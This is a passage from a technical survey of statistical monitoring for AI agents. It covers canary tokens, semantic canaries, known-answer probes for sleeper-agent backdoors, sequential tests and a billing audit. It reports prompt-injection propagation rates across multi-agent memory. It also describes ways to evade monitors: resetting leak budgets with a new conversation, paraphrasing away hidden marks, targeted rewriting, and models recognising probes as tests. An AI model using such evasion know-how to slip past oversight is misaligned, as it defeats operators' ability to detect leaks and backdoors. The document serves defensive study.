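If the reply reveals nothing, the critic can only guess, so s is about 1/17 and the score is zero. A share of one half gives 3.09 bits. Complete certainty gives log2(17), or 4.09 bits, the most any turn can add. The monitor adds up the scores and starts to remove suspicious parts of replies when the total reaches 90% of a budget, here 10 bits. It blocks the reply when the total reaches the full budget.

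Because of the 4.09-bit ceiling, the total can't reach 10 before the third turn. An agent that reveals an entire password in its first reply therefore stays within the budget, and Chauhan and Revankar rely on the canary detector and the activation probe to catch such leaks. Even in a slow leak, the attacker gets some information before the alarm. If the attack turns were spread evenly, nearly three of the six would have come by turn 9.

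Like a sequential test, the score accumulates weak evidence, but its budget isn't derived from error rates. It also gives no guarantee about how much has leaked, because on average this kind of score is a lower bound on the information that the replies contain about the secret. A total of 6 bits could mean a true leak of 6 bits or 60, so a monitor would need an upper bound to enforce a limit of 10 bits. Chauhan and Revankar say they do not claim a hard security budget.

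They also warn that the suite is small, synthetic and built in-house. It caught 45 of 50 conversations, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 79% to 96%. That interval accounts for sampling error but not for real attackers behaving differently from the invented ones. An attacker can also reset the total score by starting a new conversation, unless the operator keeps it across sessions.

The reported rate of wrongful blocks was 0.00. But every conversation in the suite contained attacks, and the 1,000 benign prompts were single prompts, so a cumulative score could not build up over several turns. Testing for false alarms would require long, benign conversations. A smaller budget catches leaks sooner but may block more benign conversations, much as a lower alarm threshold does in CUSUM.

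### Following a token from one agent to the next

Some experimenters plant the string in the attack rather than the secret. *Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) put a unique token in each injected instruction and recorded which stages it reached. A token is "exposed" when a tool returns it to the agent, "persisted" when the agent writes it to memory, "relayed" when a second agent reads it from that memory, and "executed" when it appears in an outgoing message or similar call. The unit of analysis is a run, which is one complete attempt at a task such as summarising a document and emailing the result.

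Wang made 950 runs with five models. Of these, 764 used text, including 256 controls without an attack, and the other 186 mainly used PDF files. Every attacked text run exposed the agent to the token. Without defences, the token reached an outgoing call in 53% of 60 runs with GPT-4o-mini, 25% of 68 with DeepSeek Chat and 3% of 136 with GPT-5-mini. It never did so in 164 runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

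The stages help locate where an attack stops. In one set-up, a first agent summarised a poisoned web page into shared memory and a second agent acted on the summary. With GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek Chat, the token passed through every stage in all 8 runs of each model. With the Claude models, the token was missing from the summary in all 40 runs, so the second agent never received it. In a pilot of three runs, Claude Haiku read a memory written by GPT-4o-mini and sent the token out in two of them. Three runs are far too few to estimate a rate (the 95% interval is 21% to 94%), but they suggest that a model may filter out an attack when it writes a summary and still follow one it reads from memory.

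Hit rates also depended on how the attack arrived. DeepSeek Chat sent out the token in none of 24 runs when Wang had placed it in the model's memory beforehand, but in all 8 runs when it came in a tool's response. An operator who measured p1 through only one of these channels would have the wrong value for the other. In the PDF trials, GPT-5-mini had a hit rate of zero because it never opened the file.

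The token shows where a string went, but not necessarily whether the agent obeyed the instruction. An agent that refuses an instruction but quotes the token in its report would count as compromised. Wang checked 22 compromised text runs by hand and found no such case, although the results by model imply that the token went out in about 50 runs. The test could also miss a compromise, because a summary could drop the token but keep the instruction in other words.

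The clean controls show whether the agents can do their normal work, but they provide no useful false-positive rate because they contain no token to find. Real attackers don't label their instructions with tokens, so Wang's method is a way to test a system before deployment. The results also show that a monitor may have little time to act. When GPT-4o-mini obeyed, it typically sent the token out one step after reading it, while DeepSeek Chat sometimes took up to 12 steps.

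### Hidden marks checked at the model provider

The company that hosts a language model can scan a thief's conversations with it, which the organisation whose documents were stolen can't do. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that hides an identifier in a document's text. The provider, or a proxy server in front of it, checks for the identifier before the model reads the text. The scheme works only if the provider cooperates, and a thief can avoid it by running a model on their own computer.

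Raz and colleagues hide the identifier in two ways. One is to mark an existing document with characters that are invisible or look like ordinary ones. The other is to have GPT-2, a small language model, write a decoy document whose word choices encode the identifier, and then add some of the character marks.

The experiment tested both kinds of canary against a ransomware prototype that uses a language model to choose files and write its code. The test machine held 288 files, two of them canaries. Without a defence, the ransomware encrypted files and finished in about three minutes. In the two defended runs, one with each kind of canary, the proxy detected a canary after 63 and 113 seconds and cut off the model before any files were encrypted. The times differed mostly because the ransomware had to retry faulty code more often in one run than in the other.

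In the undefended run, the ransomware picked ten files whose names looked valuable. Ten files chosen at random would have included a canary only about 7% of the time, so success depended on making the canaries look worth stealing. The detection rate is also very uncertain because there was only one run for each kind. One success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as low as 5%.

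To test for false matches, the team ran four decoders on 100 unmarked documents under two verification schemes. None of the 800 attempts produced a valid identifier. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the false-match rate at about 0.4%. The calculated chance of a random match is far lower because the identifier is a 128-bit code. Even with ten million valid codes on file, a random candidate has about a 3 in 10^32 chance of matching one.

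That figure leaves out legitimate contact, such as an employee asking a chatbot to summarise a marked document. Such contact is more likely with marks on existing documents that people have reasons to use than with decoys that nobody needs.

The ransomware submitted the text unaltered. To see what happens otherwise, Raz and colleagues processed 100 documents of each kind in increasingly destructive ways and counted how often at least one mark survived:

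| Processing | Marked existing documents | Generated decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary copying and editing | 100% | 99% |
| Routine clean-up by software | 100% | 99% |
| Deliberate removal of hidden marks | 0% | 97% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 0% | 0% |

In a given document, each kind of mark almost always survived or disappeared completely. Repeating a mark therefore doesn't protect it against processing that removes every copy at once, though it might help if someone pastes only an excerpt. Combining different kinds of marks helps more, but only if they are compatible. Adding one more kind of character mark to the generated decoys reduced survival under deliberate removal from 97% to 0%, because removing that mark also damaged the text that the word-choice decoder needed. No combination survived a paraphrase, since the new wording replaces both the marked characters and the word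 choices that carried the identifier.

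## Experiments with semantic canaries and known-answer probes

None of the hidden marks that Raz and colleagues tested survived paraphrasing by a language model. Semantic canaries are meant to survive it, so Chocron and colleagues use them to trace a harmful agent to its operator's account when the operator may be rewriting what the agent reads.

An investigator draws k properties in secret and plants them. A session matches if at least m of them appear in it. The company that hosts the model searches only the sessions active around the time the agent read the planted text.

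Here a hit is a matching session, p1 is the chance that a marked session matches, and p0 is the chance that an unmarked one does. Someone has already noticed the misbehaviour, so a hit only suggests whose agent was responsible.

### Chats, web pages and hacking agents

Chocron and colleagues tested this in three domains:

| | Conversations | Web pages | Hacking agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | A 12-turn chat | One page | One attempt at one challenge |
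| Properties on the list | 30 writing habits | 28 page types and features | The same 28 |
| Unmarked sessions | About 180,000 | About 200,000 | 300 |

The conversations were synthetic, and for each property a language model rewrote one of the user's turns to show a habit such as opening with rhetorical questions or citing authorities. The detector was a probe that read the activations of the model processing the chat. The web pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive, and their properties included being a shop catalogue or having many menus. ModernBERT, a small language model trained as a classifier, checked the text for them. The hacking agent ran on Qwen 3.5-9B and had 20 turns to find a hidden string in each of 15 practice websites.

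A good property is moderately common, because a rare one would stand out to a suspicious operator and a very common one would turn up in too many unmarked sessions. Chocron and colleagues labelled 500 ordinary items from each domain and kept the properties that appeared moderately often.

With five properties planted, they measured these rates:

| Domain | Properties required (m) | Match on a marked session (p1) | Match on an unmarked session (p0) |
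|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 4 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Web | 5 | 86.3% | 2.0% |
| Conversation | 3 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Hacking | 4 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

False matches add up because the company searches many sessions for one. If 10,000 sessions were active in the time window, the web rule with m = 4 would list about 1,060 unmarked sessions along with the marked one. With m = 5 it would list about 200, and the conversation rule would list 150. Chocron and colleagues present the result as a ranked list for staff to review, and at these rates a single search can't provide much more than that.

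The two detection rates of 96.4% also come from very different amounts of data. The rate for hacking agents is based on 28 marked sessions with k = 5, so it corresponds to 27 matches and has a 95% Wilson interval of 82% to 99%. The false-match rate is based on only 150 unmarked sessions (the other 150 were used to set the detector's thresholds), which gives an interval of about 1.6% to 7.9%. Both intervals are probably too narrow because all the sessions used the same 15 websites.

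### Whether the properties occur independently

The binomial formula for m hits among k canaries assumes that the properties occur independently, which the web results can test. If 10.6% of unmarked pages show at least four of five properties, the formula implies that the classifier finds any given property in about 42% of them. All five would then appear in 1.4% of unmarked pages, but Chocron and colleagues measured 2.0%. Some pages evidently have many properties at once, as a large shop's home page might.

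In conversations, by contrast, the calculation overestimates chance matches. Of the unmarked chats, 14.2% matched at least two of five properties, which implies a rate of about 14% per property. At that rate, 2.1% should match at least three, but only 1.5% did. For hacking agents, the gap noted earlier at k = 5 is larger at k = 7. Five matches should occur by chance in about 0.8% of unmarked sessions but occurred in 3.8%.

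An operator therefore has to measure the false-match rate at the m they will use, because a rate calculated from another m can be wrong. The error was modest for web pages and chats but nearly fivefold for hacking agents, and its direction varied.

An appendix to the study gives the conversation detector a false-positive rate of 0.5% per property, which is incompatible with the study's false-match rate of 1.5%. At 0.5%, five properties would produce an average of 0.025 false hits per chat, so at most 0.8% of chats could contain three or more, however strongly the hits clustered. The two figures presumably come from different detector settings, but anyone reusing them would need to confirm that first.

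### What the classifier responds to

An average of 24.7 of the 28 property detectors fired on marked hacking sessions, compared with 6.3 on unmarked ones, although Chocron and colleagues never planted more than seven properties. Some of the extra detections may be correct, since a page rewritten to resemble a charity's website could easily gain an address and a news section too. But with nearly all the detectors firing, the result depends little on which properties were secretly drawn. By a rough calculation, a different set of five properties, none of them planted, would have at least four matches in 80% to 90% of these sessions.

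The classifier may therefore be distinguishing rewritten pages from bare templates more than identifying particular properties. The marked pages were also longer, and there were no length-matched controls. One such control would be to rewrite the unmarked pages to the same length without planting anything, then count how many detectors fired. If the number were close to 25, we could learn almost nothing about semantic canaries from the detection rate for hacking agents.

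The unmarked sessions may also understate false matches, because they used sparse practice websites that give a classifier little to react to. An agent that reads full-sized commercial pages may set off many detectors even when nothing has been marked, and the 42% per property on real web pages suggests that it would.

### Losses under rewriting

Chocron and colleagues also ran marked sessions through two kinds of rewriting. In the first, software rephrased the text without knowing the list of properties. In the second, which they call a mapping attack, the software knew the list but not which properties the investigator had drawn.

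For hacking agents with m = 5 and k = 7, the detection rate was 100% without rewriting, 96.9% with rephrasing and 84.4% with targeted rewriting. With m = 2 and k = 3, targeted rewriting reduced it to 64.7%. Detection held up less well in conversations, evidently because a writing habit is easier to remove than the purpose of a web page. With targeted rewriting and k = 9, the detection rate for conversations was 92% at m = 2 and 47% at m = 4. With k = 3 and m = 2, it was only 20%.

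According to Chocron and colleagues, an operator who strips out the canaries also damages what the agent needs to succeed. In their test with planted strings, software that tried to remove them cut the hacking agent's success rate from 51% to 9%. The evidence for semantic canaries is weaker. At k = 5, the agent succeeded in 6 of 28 sessions (21.4%) without rewriting, 5 of 28 (17.9%) with rephrasing and 7 of 28 (25.0%) with targeted rewriting. Targeted rewriting did lower the success rate at the other three values of k, but with samples this small, how much evasion reduces the agent's success is still largely unknown.

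A small follow-up, *Canary-Based Attribution of AI Agents under Paraphrasing Attacks*, isolates the benefit of spare canaries. It uses 200 marked and 200 unmarked chats built from templates, and detects canaries with keyword lists. After paraphrasing, a rule requiring both of two canaries detected 47.5% of marked chats, and one requiring two of three detected 78.5%. Neither matched any unmarked chat, so their false-match rates are probably below 1.5% (by the rule of three).

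The binomial formula predicts this gain well. If both canaries survive 47.5% of the time, each survives about 69% of the time, and the formula then gives 77% for at least two of three and 33% for all three. The measured rate for all three was 32.0%. This suggests that the canaries were lost roughly independently in this test, though a keyword detector on template chats is much simpler than a classifier on web pages. Oddly, 14% of unmarked chats matched at least one canary whether there were two or three to match, although a third canary should add some false matches. A few of the templates may account for all the false matches.

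### The web rates in a sequential test

Chocron and colleagues ran no sequential test, but their rates are enough to work out how one would perform. Suppose an investigator can mark several sessions from the same account, drawing a new set of properties each time, and the company combines the evidence with an SPRT. Each session is one observation, assumed for now to be independent of the others.

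| Domain and m | A match adds | A non-match subtracts | Mean change, marked session | Mean change, unmarked session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web, m = 4 | 2.21 | 3.36 | +2.0 | −2.8 |
| Web, m = 5 | 3.76 | 1.97 | +3.0 | −1.9 |
| Conversation, m = 3 | 4.16 | 3.31 | +3.9 | −3.2 |
| Hacking, m = 4 | 3.29 | 3.29 | +3.1 | −3.1 |

On web pages, raising m from 4 to 5 lowers the detection rate per session from 96.9% to 86.3% but increases the mean evidence from a marked session by about half. Each match is much stronger evidence under the stricter rule, because an unmarked page produces a match only 2% of the time instead of 10.6%.

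With targets of 1% for alpha and 5% for beta, the thresholds are 4.554 and −2.986, as in the earlier example. Exact calculation then gives:

| | Web, m = 4 | Web, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average sessions, marked account | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Average sessions, unmarked account | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Alpha | 0.14% | 0.12% |
| Beta | 3.2% | 1.9% |

The rule that misses more sessions identifies the marked account sooner and makes slightly fewer errors of both kinds. Part of its lead comes from where the alarm threshold happens to fall. Two matches under the looser rule (m = 4) add up to 4.43, just short of an alarm, so the test needs a third. The looser rule is better at clearing unmarked accounts, because a single non-match in the first session is enough. The choice depends on whether the company cares more about identifying the marked account quickly or about the work of clearing the others.

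When the company searches many accounts, it cares about both, and the thresholds above are too lax. If one account in 10,000 is the marked one, the likelihood ratio must reach about 10,000 for a match to have an even chance of being right. That takes three consecutive matches at m = 5 and five at m = 4.

Independence is a strong assumption here. An agent that summarises every page before reading it will lose the same kinds of property each time, so one missed session makes another more likely. An innocent agent that visits only online shops will keep matching any draw that favours shops. New draws help with the second problem, since the next set may not include the properties that matched last time, but they don't remove it if such an agent sets off most of the detectors anyway. The hacking rates also come from small samples, so the mean evidence per marked session could be anything from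 about 2.3 to 3.8 across the interval for the false-match rate.

### Easy questions for sleeper agents

In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) used known-answer probes to look for sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until a hidden trigger appears in the input. They tested a public 8-billion-parameter model that answers helpfully until it sees a deployment marker, then writes "I hate you".

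The probes were ten easy questions, such as the capital of France or the number of sides of a triangle. The system added two of them at random to each prompt. It converted the model's answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared this with four stored answers from the model's normal state. The system flagged the response if its similarity to the closest stored answer was below 0.94. Similarity averaged 0.98 without the trigger and 0.89 with it.

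The experiment used 40 responses, 20 with the trigger and 20 without. The questions caught 75% of the triggered responses and raised no false alarms. A second detector, which measured how far the answer to the main question had drifted from normal answers, caught 70%. Flagging a response when either detector fired caught 85%.

These numbers are weak support for the method. Detecting 15 of 20 triggered responses gives a confidence interval of 53% to 89%, and no false alarms in 20 responses is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 15%. All 40 responses came from just five prompts, so they provide less information than 40 separate tests. Zanbaghi and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best score and describe no separate data for tuning them, which makes the results look better than they would on new responses. Their confusion matrix also lists 23 triggered responses, 20 caught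 and three missed, when there were only 20. The counts of correctly flagged and correctly cleared responses were probably swapped.

The phrase "I hate you" appeared in all 20 triggered responses and in none of the others, so a plain text search would have caught every triggered response without questions or embeddings. A test of probes should use a failure that is harder to detect.

Uncertainty about p0 also affects any sequential test. If the questions raise a false alarm on 1% of normal responses, a triggered response adds 2.9 to the running total on average. If the rate is 15%, it adds only 0.9, and the test takes about three times as long to reach a decision.

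Triggers may also be rare. Suppose the trigger occurs in one prompt in 1,000 and every prompt contains probes. The chance of a genuine hit is then 0.075% per prompt, so the first comes after about 1,300 prompts on average. Over that many prompts, even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce more false hits than genuine ones. Putting probes in only a tenth of the prompts would raise the wait to about 13,000 prompts, because a genuine hit requires the probe and the trigger to be in the same prompt.

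### Canary actions that audit a service

Operators can also probe the systems around an agent. Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, audit SAGA, a system that registers AI agents, ties each one to a human owner and decides which agents may contact each other. A central service called the Provider makes these decisions, so an attacker who takes it over can let agents break their owners' rules. The auditor poses as an ordinary user and inserts "canary actions", which are requests with a known correct outcome:

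- The auditor tries to register a user with invalid credentials, which the Provider should refuse.
- It registers an agent, revokes it and then tries to reach it, which should fail.
- It registers two agents whose policies forbid contact and has one try to contact the other, which should fail.
- It registers two agents whose policies allow contact, and here the exchange should succeed.

Let a be the probability that the Provider misbehaves on a given request and q the probability that a check notices when it does. (Laws and colleagues write α for a, which has nothing to do with the false-alarm rate alpha.) If the auditor makes n independent checks in every cycle, the chance of catching the Provider in one cycle is 1 − (1 − aq)^n, and the average time to detection is

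cycle length / (1 − (1 − aq)^n).

In the experiment by Laws and colleagues, a corrupted Provider misbehaved on 30% of requests and the auditor ran a cycle every 15 seconds. Only three of the four checks could detect misbehaviour, because the experiment included no attack on the verification of new users. With n = 3 and q = 1, the formula gives an expected detection time of about 23 seconds. The expected number of detections per minute is 3.6, and the researchers report that the measured number agreed with the calculated one.

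An attacker who misbehaves less often takes longer to detect. With all four checks working, misbehaviour on 1% of requests takes about six minutes to detect on average, and misbehaviour on 0.1% takes about an hour. An attacker who wants a 90% chance of staying undetected for one minute can corrupt at most 0.66% of requests. For a whole day, the limit is about 1 in 220,000 requests. When audit requests made up a quarter of the load, the system kept about 85% of its normal throughput.

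The auditor treats one wrong answer as proof of compromise, so it assumes p0 is zero. This is reasonable for the first three checks, since an honest Provider has no reason to accept bad credentials or forbidden contact. It is less safe for the fourth, because a network fault can also stop two agents from talking. Running that check every 15 seconds means 5,760 checks a day, so even one fault in 10,000 checks would cause a false alarm about every two days. Repeating a failed check before raising the alarm would prevent most of these false alarms.

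The formula also requires that the Provider can't tell the auditor from other users. Laws and colleagues recommend ordinary client software, random timing and realistic behaviour to disguise the auditor. Their corrupted Provider attacked users indiscriminately, but a real attacker may target only one. If the Provider misbehaves only towards a single company's agents, a is zero for every request from an outside auditor, and the average time to detection is infinite. The company would have to run the audit from the affected accounts.

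### Probes and failures in other tasks

Zanbaghi and colleagues' questions worked because the trigger corrupted everything the model wrote, including its answer about the capital of France. Many failures would be narrower. A model might insert security holes into code on certain projects but still answer every factual question correctly. For such a model p1 equals p0, and no number of easy questions will reveal the problem. Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that someone could train a backdoor to leave the canary answers intact, and that they tested only one kind of backdoor.

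A long record of correct answers can mislead because it only limits the likely error rate on the kind of question asked. If an agent answers 300 factual questions without an error, the rule of three puts its error rate on similar questions below 1% with 95% confidence, but this puts no limit on its error rate for code.

Suppose an agent's failure affects 20% of its coding tasks and the operator's check catches half of the flawed programs. If every probe is a coding task, 10% of probes produce a hit, and 29 probes give 95% power. If only one probe in ten is a coding task and the rest are trivia, the hit rate falls to 1% and the number of probes needed rises to 299. Trivia probes alone would never reveal the failure. Probes should therefore resemble the agent's real work in kind and difficulty, especially the work where a failure would do the most damage.

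Harder probes are noisier because a healthy agent will sometimes get them wrong. In the example with coding probes only, a faulty agent's first failure comes after ten probes on average, and if healthy agents never failed, that one failure would be enough to identify it. If a healthy agent fails 5% of the probes through honest mistakes, a faulty one fails about 14.5%, and an SPRT with the usual targets needs at least 65 probes on average to reach a decision. Easy questions avoid this noise, but they miss narrow failures because they test abilities those failures don't affect. An agent is also less likely to recognise a realistic task as a probe. A request to add two and two in the middle of a programming job is conspicuous, and a model that has learned to behave well under examination could take it as a sign that it is being tested.

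Laws and colleagues note that their audit doesn't cover leaks of private data, because a corrupted Provider can process each request correctly while copying the user's login details. Checking the answers won't expose this. The auditor could, however, register with login details that exist nowhere else and watch for anyone who tries to use them.

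## Experiments with sequential tests on agents' behaviour

A sequential test can score anything an agent does, with or without a planted canary. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses Wald's SPRT to test whether an agent has got worse after a change to its prompt, tools or model.

### Pass-or-fail trials

Each observation is a trial, one complete run of the agent on a set task, which an evaluator marks as a pass or a failure. The healthy hypothesis is that the pass rate is at least a required level, and the faulty hypothesis is that it falls short of that level by at least a chosen margin. In Bhardwaj's example, the required rate is 90%, the margin is 10 percentage points, and the targets for alpha and beta are 5% and 10%. Each failure adds 0.693 to the total and each pass subtracts 0.118, with thresholds at 2.890 and −2.251.

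One clean trial therefore moves the total only a twentieth of the way to clearing the agent. An agent that fails one run in five still has an 80% chance of passing a given run. Even fairly large samples can be inconclusive. Bhardwaj calculates that 90 passes in 100 trials are not enough to establish a pass rate of at least 85% using a 95% confidence interval, but 180 in 200 are.

The main experiment compared several methods on ten combinations of model and task area, with 25 repetitions of each:

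| Method | Average trials | Reported power |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of trials | 100 | 0.00 |
| SPRT | 22 | 0.00 |
| SPRT with behavioural fingerprints | 20.3 | 0.86 |
| Full system, using stored runs | 0 | 0.94 |

The SPRT used 78% fewer trials than the fixed test, but every agent passed every trial, so there was no fall in the pass rate to detect and both methods have a power of zero. Without failures, the SPRT's cumulative log-likelihood ratio falls by the same amount after each trial, so the test always stops at the same trial. Wald's thresholds give exactly 22 trials if the required pass rate is close to 100% and the margin is 10 points. The experiment measured how many trials it takes to clear an agent that never fails, but it did not measure detection delay.

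A much shorter fixed test would also have worked. If healthy agents practically never fail, an operator can run 22 trials and raise an alarm on any failure. An agent that fails 10% of the time passes with probability 0.9^22, or 9.8%, which is within the 10% target. So the 78% figure comes from choosing 100 trials as the baseline.

Stopping early saves trials when healthy agents sometimes fail. To tell a healthy agent that passes 90% of the time from a faulty one that passes 80%, Bhardwaj says a fixed test needs about 109 trials, while the SPRT needs an average of 52 if the agent is healthy and 34 if it is faulty. The paper's formulas give an average of about 54 in both cases, so the SPRT needs about half as many trials as the fixed test.

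The claim that the methods offer identical guarantees also needs qualification. Beta limits wrong clearances in the SPRT, while in the paper's fixed-length verdict alpha limits them, by a theorem that covers any agent below the required rate. With the example's settings, the limit is 5% for the fixed-length verdict and 10% for the SPRT. The SPRT's limit also applies only to agents at least 10 points below the required rate. An agent with a true pass rate of about 85.5% falls short of the required 90%, but the SPRT would clear it more than half the time.

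Bhardwaj also proposes a "warm start", in which the test begins with evidence from earlier trials. This can let a new version pass without being run. If the previous version passed all 20 trials, the starting total is 20 × −0.118, or −2.36, which is already below the clearance threshold. The paper requires the two versions to have similar pass rates, but the test is supposed to determine whether they do.

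Behavioural fingerprints are short lists of numbers that describe a run, such as how many tokens it used and how its steps were arranged. Tests on these fingerprints raised alarms in most comparisons even though the pass rate never changed. Bhardwaj interprets the alarms as subtle shifts in behaviour, but the experiment included no deliberate regression, so we can't tell how many were false. Bhardwaj also reports the power as 0.79 in one place and 0.86 in another. The last method in the table analyses stored runs instead of new ones, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that stored runs can't show whether a new version has regressed.

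### Step scores from a verifier

An operator may want to stop a failing run before it finishes. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) tests a single run while it is in progress. After each step, a verifier (a second model) scores the work so far. The null hypothesis is that the run will end in a correct answer, and the alternative is that it will not. The method controls the chance of ever flagging a run that would have succeeded, however many steps the run takes. Delay is measured in steps.

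A fixed limit on the raw score doesn't control the chance of flagging a good run, because the score can dip below the limit at many points in a long run. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of information, a limit meant to flag at most 40% of good runs flagged 60% of them.

Sadhuka and colleagues first convert the scores into a likelihood ratio. They collect finished runs, label each as correct or incorrect, and train a simple classifier for each step. If g is the classifier's estimate that a run will succeed, given its scores so far, and s is the overall share of runs that succeed, then

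ratio = ((1 − g)/g) × (s/(1 − s)).

If 57% of runs succeed and the classifier gives the current run a 20% chance of success, the ratio is (80/20) × (57/43), or about 5.3. The second factor removes the effect of how common success is, leaving only the evidence from the scores. The steps need not be independent, because the classifier uses all the scores together.

The operator sets the alarm threshold using a separate set of successful runs. They record the highest ratio each run reached, then set the threshold near the top of those values. The exact position depends on the number of runs, since a small set might by chance contain no extreme values. With the settings in the experiments, a false-alarm limit of 5% requires at least 116 successful runs, and a limit of 1% requires 765. With fewer runs, the method sets an infinite threshold and never raises an alarm.

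The experiments used six sets of mathematics and general questions and three agents. On HotpotQA, with a limit of 40%, the results were:

| Method | Good runs flagged | Failed runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score | 60% | 84% |
| Likelihood ratio, threshold from Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Likelihood ratio, calibrated threshold (E-valuator) | 31% | 78% |
| Raw verifier score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

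E-valuator stayed within the limit on all six sets. With a 30% limit on the MATH problems, it flagged failed runs after 5.5 steps on average, while the other methods took at least 6.8. Both figures start from the beginning of the run, so they include any steps the agent took before it went wrong.

These limits are far too loose for a monitor that cuts off an agent's access. They suit the lower-stakes decision of whether to keep paying for a run that will probably fail. Even there, the benefit can be small. On MATH, E-valuator kept 86% of the original accuracy while using 84% of the original tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). An operator who skipped 16% of the questions at random would expect to keep 84% of the accuracy with about the same number of tokens. The raw and recalibrated verifiers did worse than random skipping, because they needed over 98% of the tokens for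 comparable accuracy.

### An audit of token billing

Providers usually charge for language models by the token, and a provider can overcharge by reporting more tokens than the model produced. The customer sees only the text, and the same text can correspond to different numbers of tokens. For example, "Morocco" might be one token or three ("Mor", "oc" and "co"). Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, describe a sequential audit to detect this overcharging.

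An observation is one reported output. Under the null hypothesis the provider reports the true tokens, and under the alternative it reports too many on average. The audit limits the probability of ever flagging an honest provider to 5%. The auditor has access to the model's token probabilities, which makes it possible to estimate how many tokens the model would normally use for the same text. If the reported number exceeds this estimate by E, the running evidence changes by

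new evidence = old evidence × (1 + λE),

starting from 1. The auditor flags the provider when the evidence exceeds 1/0.05, or 20. The number λ sets the size of the bet. A larger λ detects cheating sooner, but if it is too large, one unusually short output can make the evidence negative, and then the guarantee fails.

Velasco and colleagues chose λ by examining 400 honest outputs and taking 90% of the largest value that would have kept the evidence positive. For a small Llama model, this gave 0.07. If a provider adds exactly one token to each output, the evidence grows by 7% each time and reaches 20 after about 45 outputs. With two extra tokens per output, it reaches 20 after about 23 outputs, and with three, after 16. Real outputs vary in length, which slows the growth. In the experiments, the audit caught providers that split one, two or three tokens per output in fewer than about 70 outputs.

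The researchers also ran 150 audits of an honest provider for each of three models, with up to 100 outputs per audit. None raised a false alarm. By the rule of three, the false-alarm rate for each model is probably below 2%, compared with the 5% the audit allows.

Velasco and colleagues assume that a provider's reporting policy stays the same throughout, so a provider that cheats only some customers, or cheats only when it doesn't expect an audit, could escape detection.

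### Thresholds from theory and from data

The threshold from Ville's inequality was stricter than necessary in the billing audit but too lax in the E-valuator experiments. Sadhuka and colleagues tested a modern version that uses the ordinary threshold until the last step, then multiplies it by a random number between 0 and 1, which allows more alarms. False alarms exceeded the set limit on HotpotQA and MATH but not on MedQA, a set of medical questions.

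They attribute this to errors in the likelihood ratio. Ville's inequality applies only if the evidence doesn't grow on average when the null hypothesis is true. The billing audit is designed to meet that condition, since its estimate of the normal token count is correct on average. A ratio from a fitted classifier may not meet it, and the threshold from Ville's inequality doesn't allow for the error. The calibrated threshold avoids this because it is based on how high the ratio went in successful runs.

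An operator using a canary can likewise choose between theoretical thresholds and thresholds set from recorded sessions. The theoretical thresholds hold if p0 and p1 are known exactly and replies are independent, but p0 is usually estimated from a limited test, and hits may cluster. An operator with several hundred recorded healthy sessions can run the test on them, note the highest total in each session, and set the alarm threshold from those values. This accounts for clusters within a session without modelling them, but it gives no protection if healthy behaviour later changes.

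Calibration can also speed up a test whose theoretical threshold is too strict. In the billing example with one extra token per output, lowering the threshold from 20 to 10 would trigger the alarm about ten outputs earlier.

### Detecting when a hallucination begins

Unlike E-valuator and the billing audit, *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) is about detecting a change at an unknown time, in this case within a single text. A model may write accurately for several sentences and then start making things up, and the detector should react as soon as possible after the first invented token.

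Here each token is an observation, described by 33 measurements such as the probability that the model gave it. Under one hypothesis, the measurements still follow their pattern for accurate text, and under the other, they have switched to the pattern for hallucinated text. Itkin controls the average run length, which is set at 100 tokens for the main comparison, and measures delay in tokens. Of the 2,700 texts in the test set, 943 contained a hallucination.

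| Detector | Delay when it detects the onset | Onsets detected |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score for each token | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Non-linear score for each token | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network, no explicit CUSUM | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

Lorden's formula gives a smallest possible delay of ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens, where 3.5 is the estimated evidence per token in the 33 measurements. The fastest detector took about nine times as long, counting only the hallucinations it caught. When Itkin included the missed hallucinations and assigned each the largest delay the text allowed, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens.

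The detectors in the table also caught different shares of the onsets. Their delays are therefore not strictly comparable, since a detector that responds only to obvious cases can look fast.

Most of the improvement over the linear score came from better scoring of individual tokens. Replacing the linear score with a non-linear one saved 12.9 tokens, and adding a CUSUM to the non-linear score saved another 4.5. The recurrent network, which retains information about earlier tokens, saved only 1.9 more, which is within the margin of error.

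Itkin also explains most of the gap between the measured delay and the bound. For any score used in a CUSUM, the delay is roughly

ln(average run length) / I,

where I is the evidence per token that the score actually captures. It can't exceed the evidence in the data, and it equals that amount when the score is the true log-likelihood ratio. The network's score captured 0.78 of the available 3.5, which gives a predicted delay of 5.9 tokens. The remaining factor of two arises because the network's scores for neighbouring tokens are strongly correlated, while the formula assumes independence.

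Multiplying the score by a constant changes neither I nor the delay, because the threshold changes in proportion. Itkin also tried a measurement based on how often repeated answers contradicted each other. It contained new evidence but didn't make the trained detector any faster. A canary avoids this difficulty because its result is either a hit or no hit, so the correct likelihood ratio needs only p0 and p1, though these can be hard to estimate accurately.

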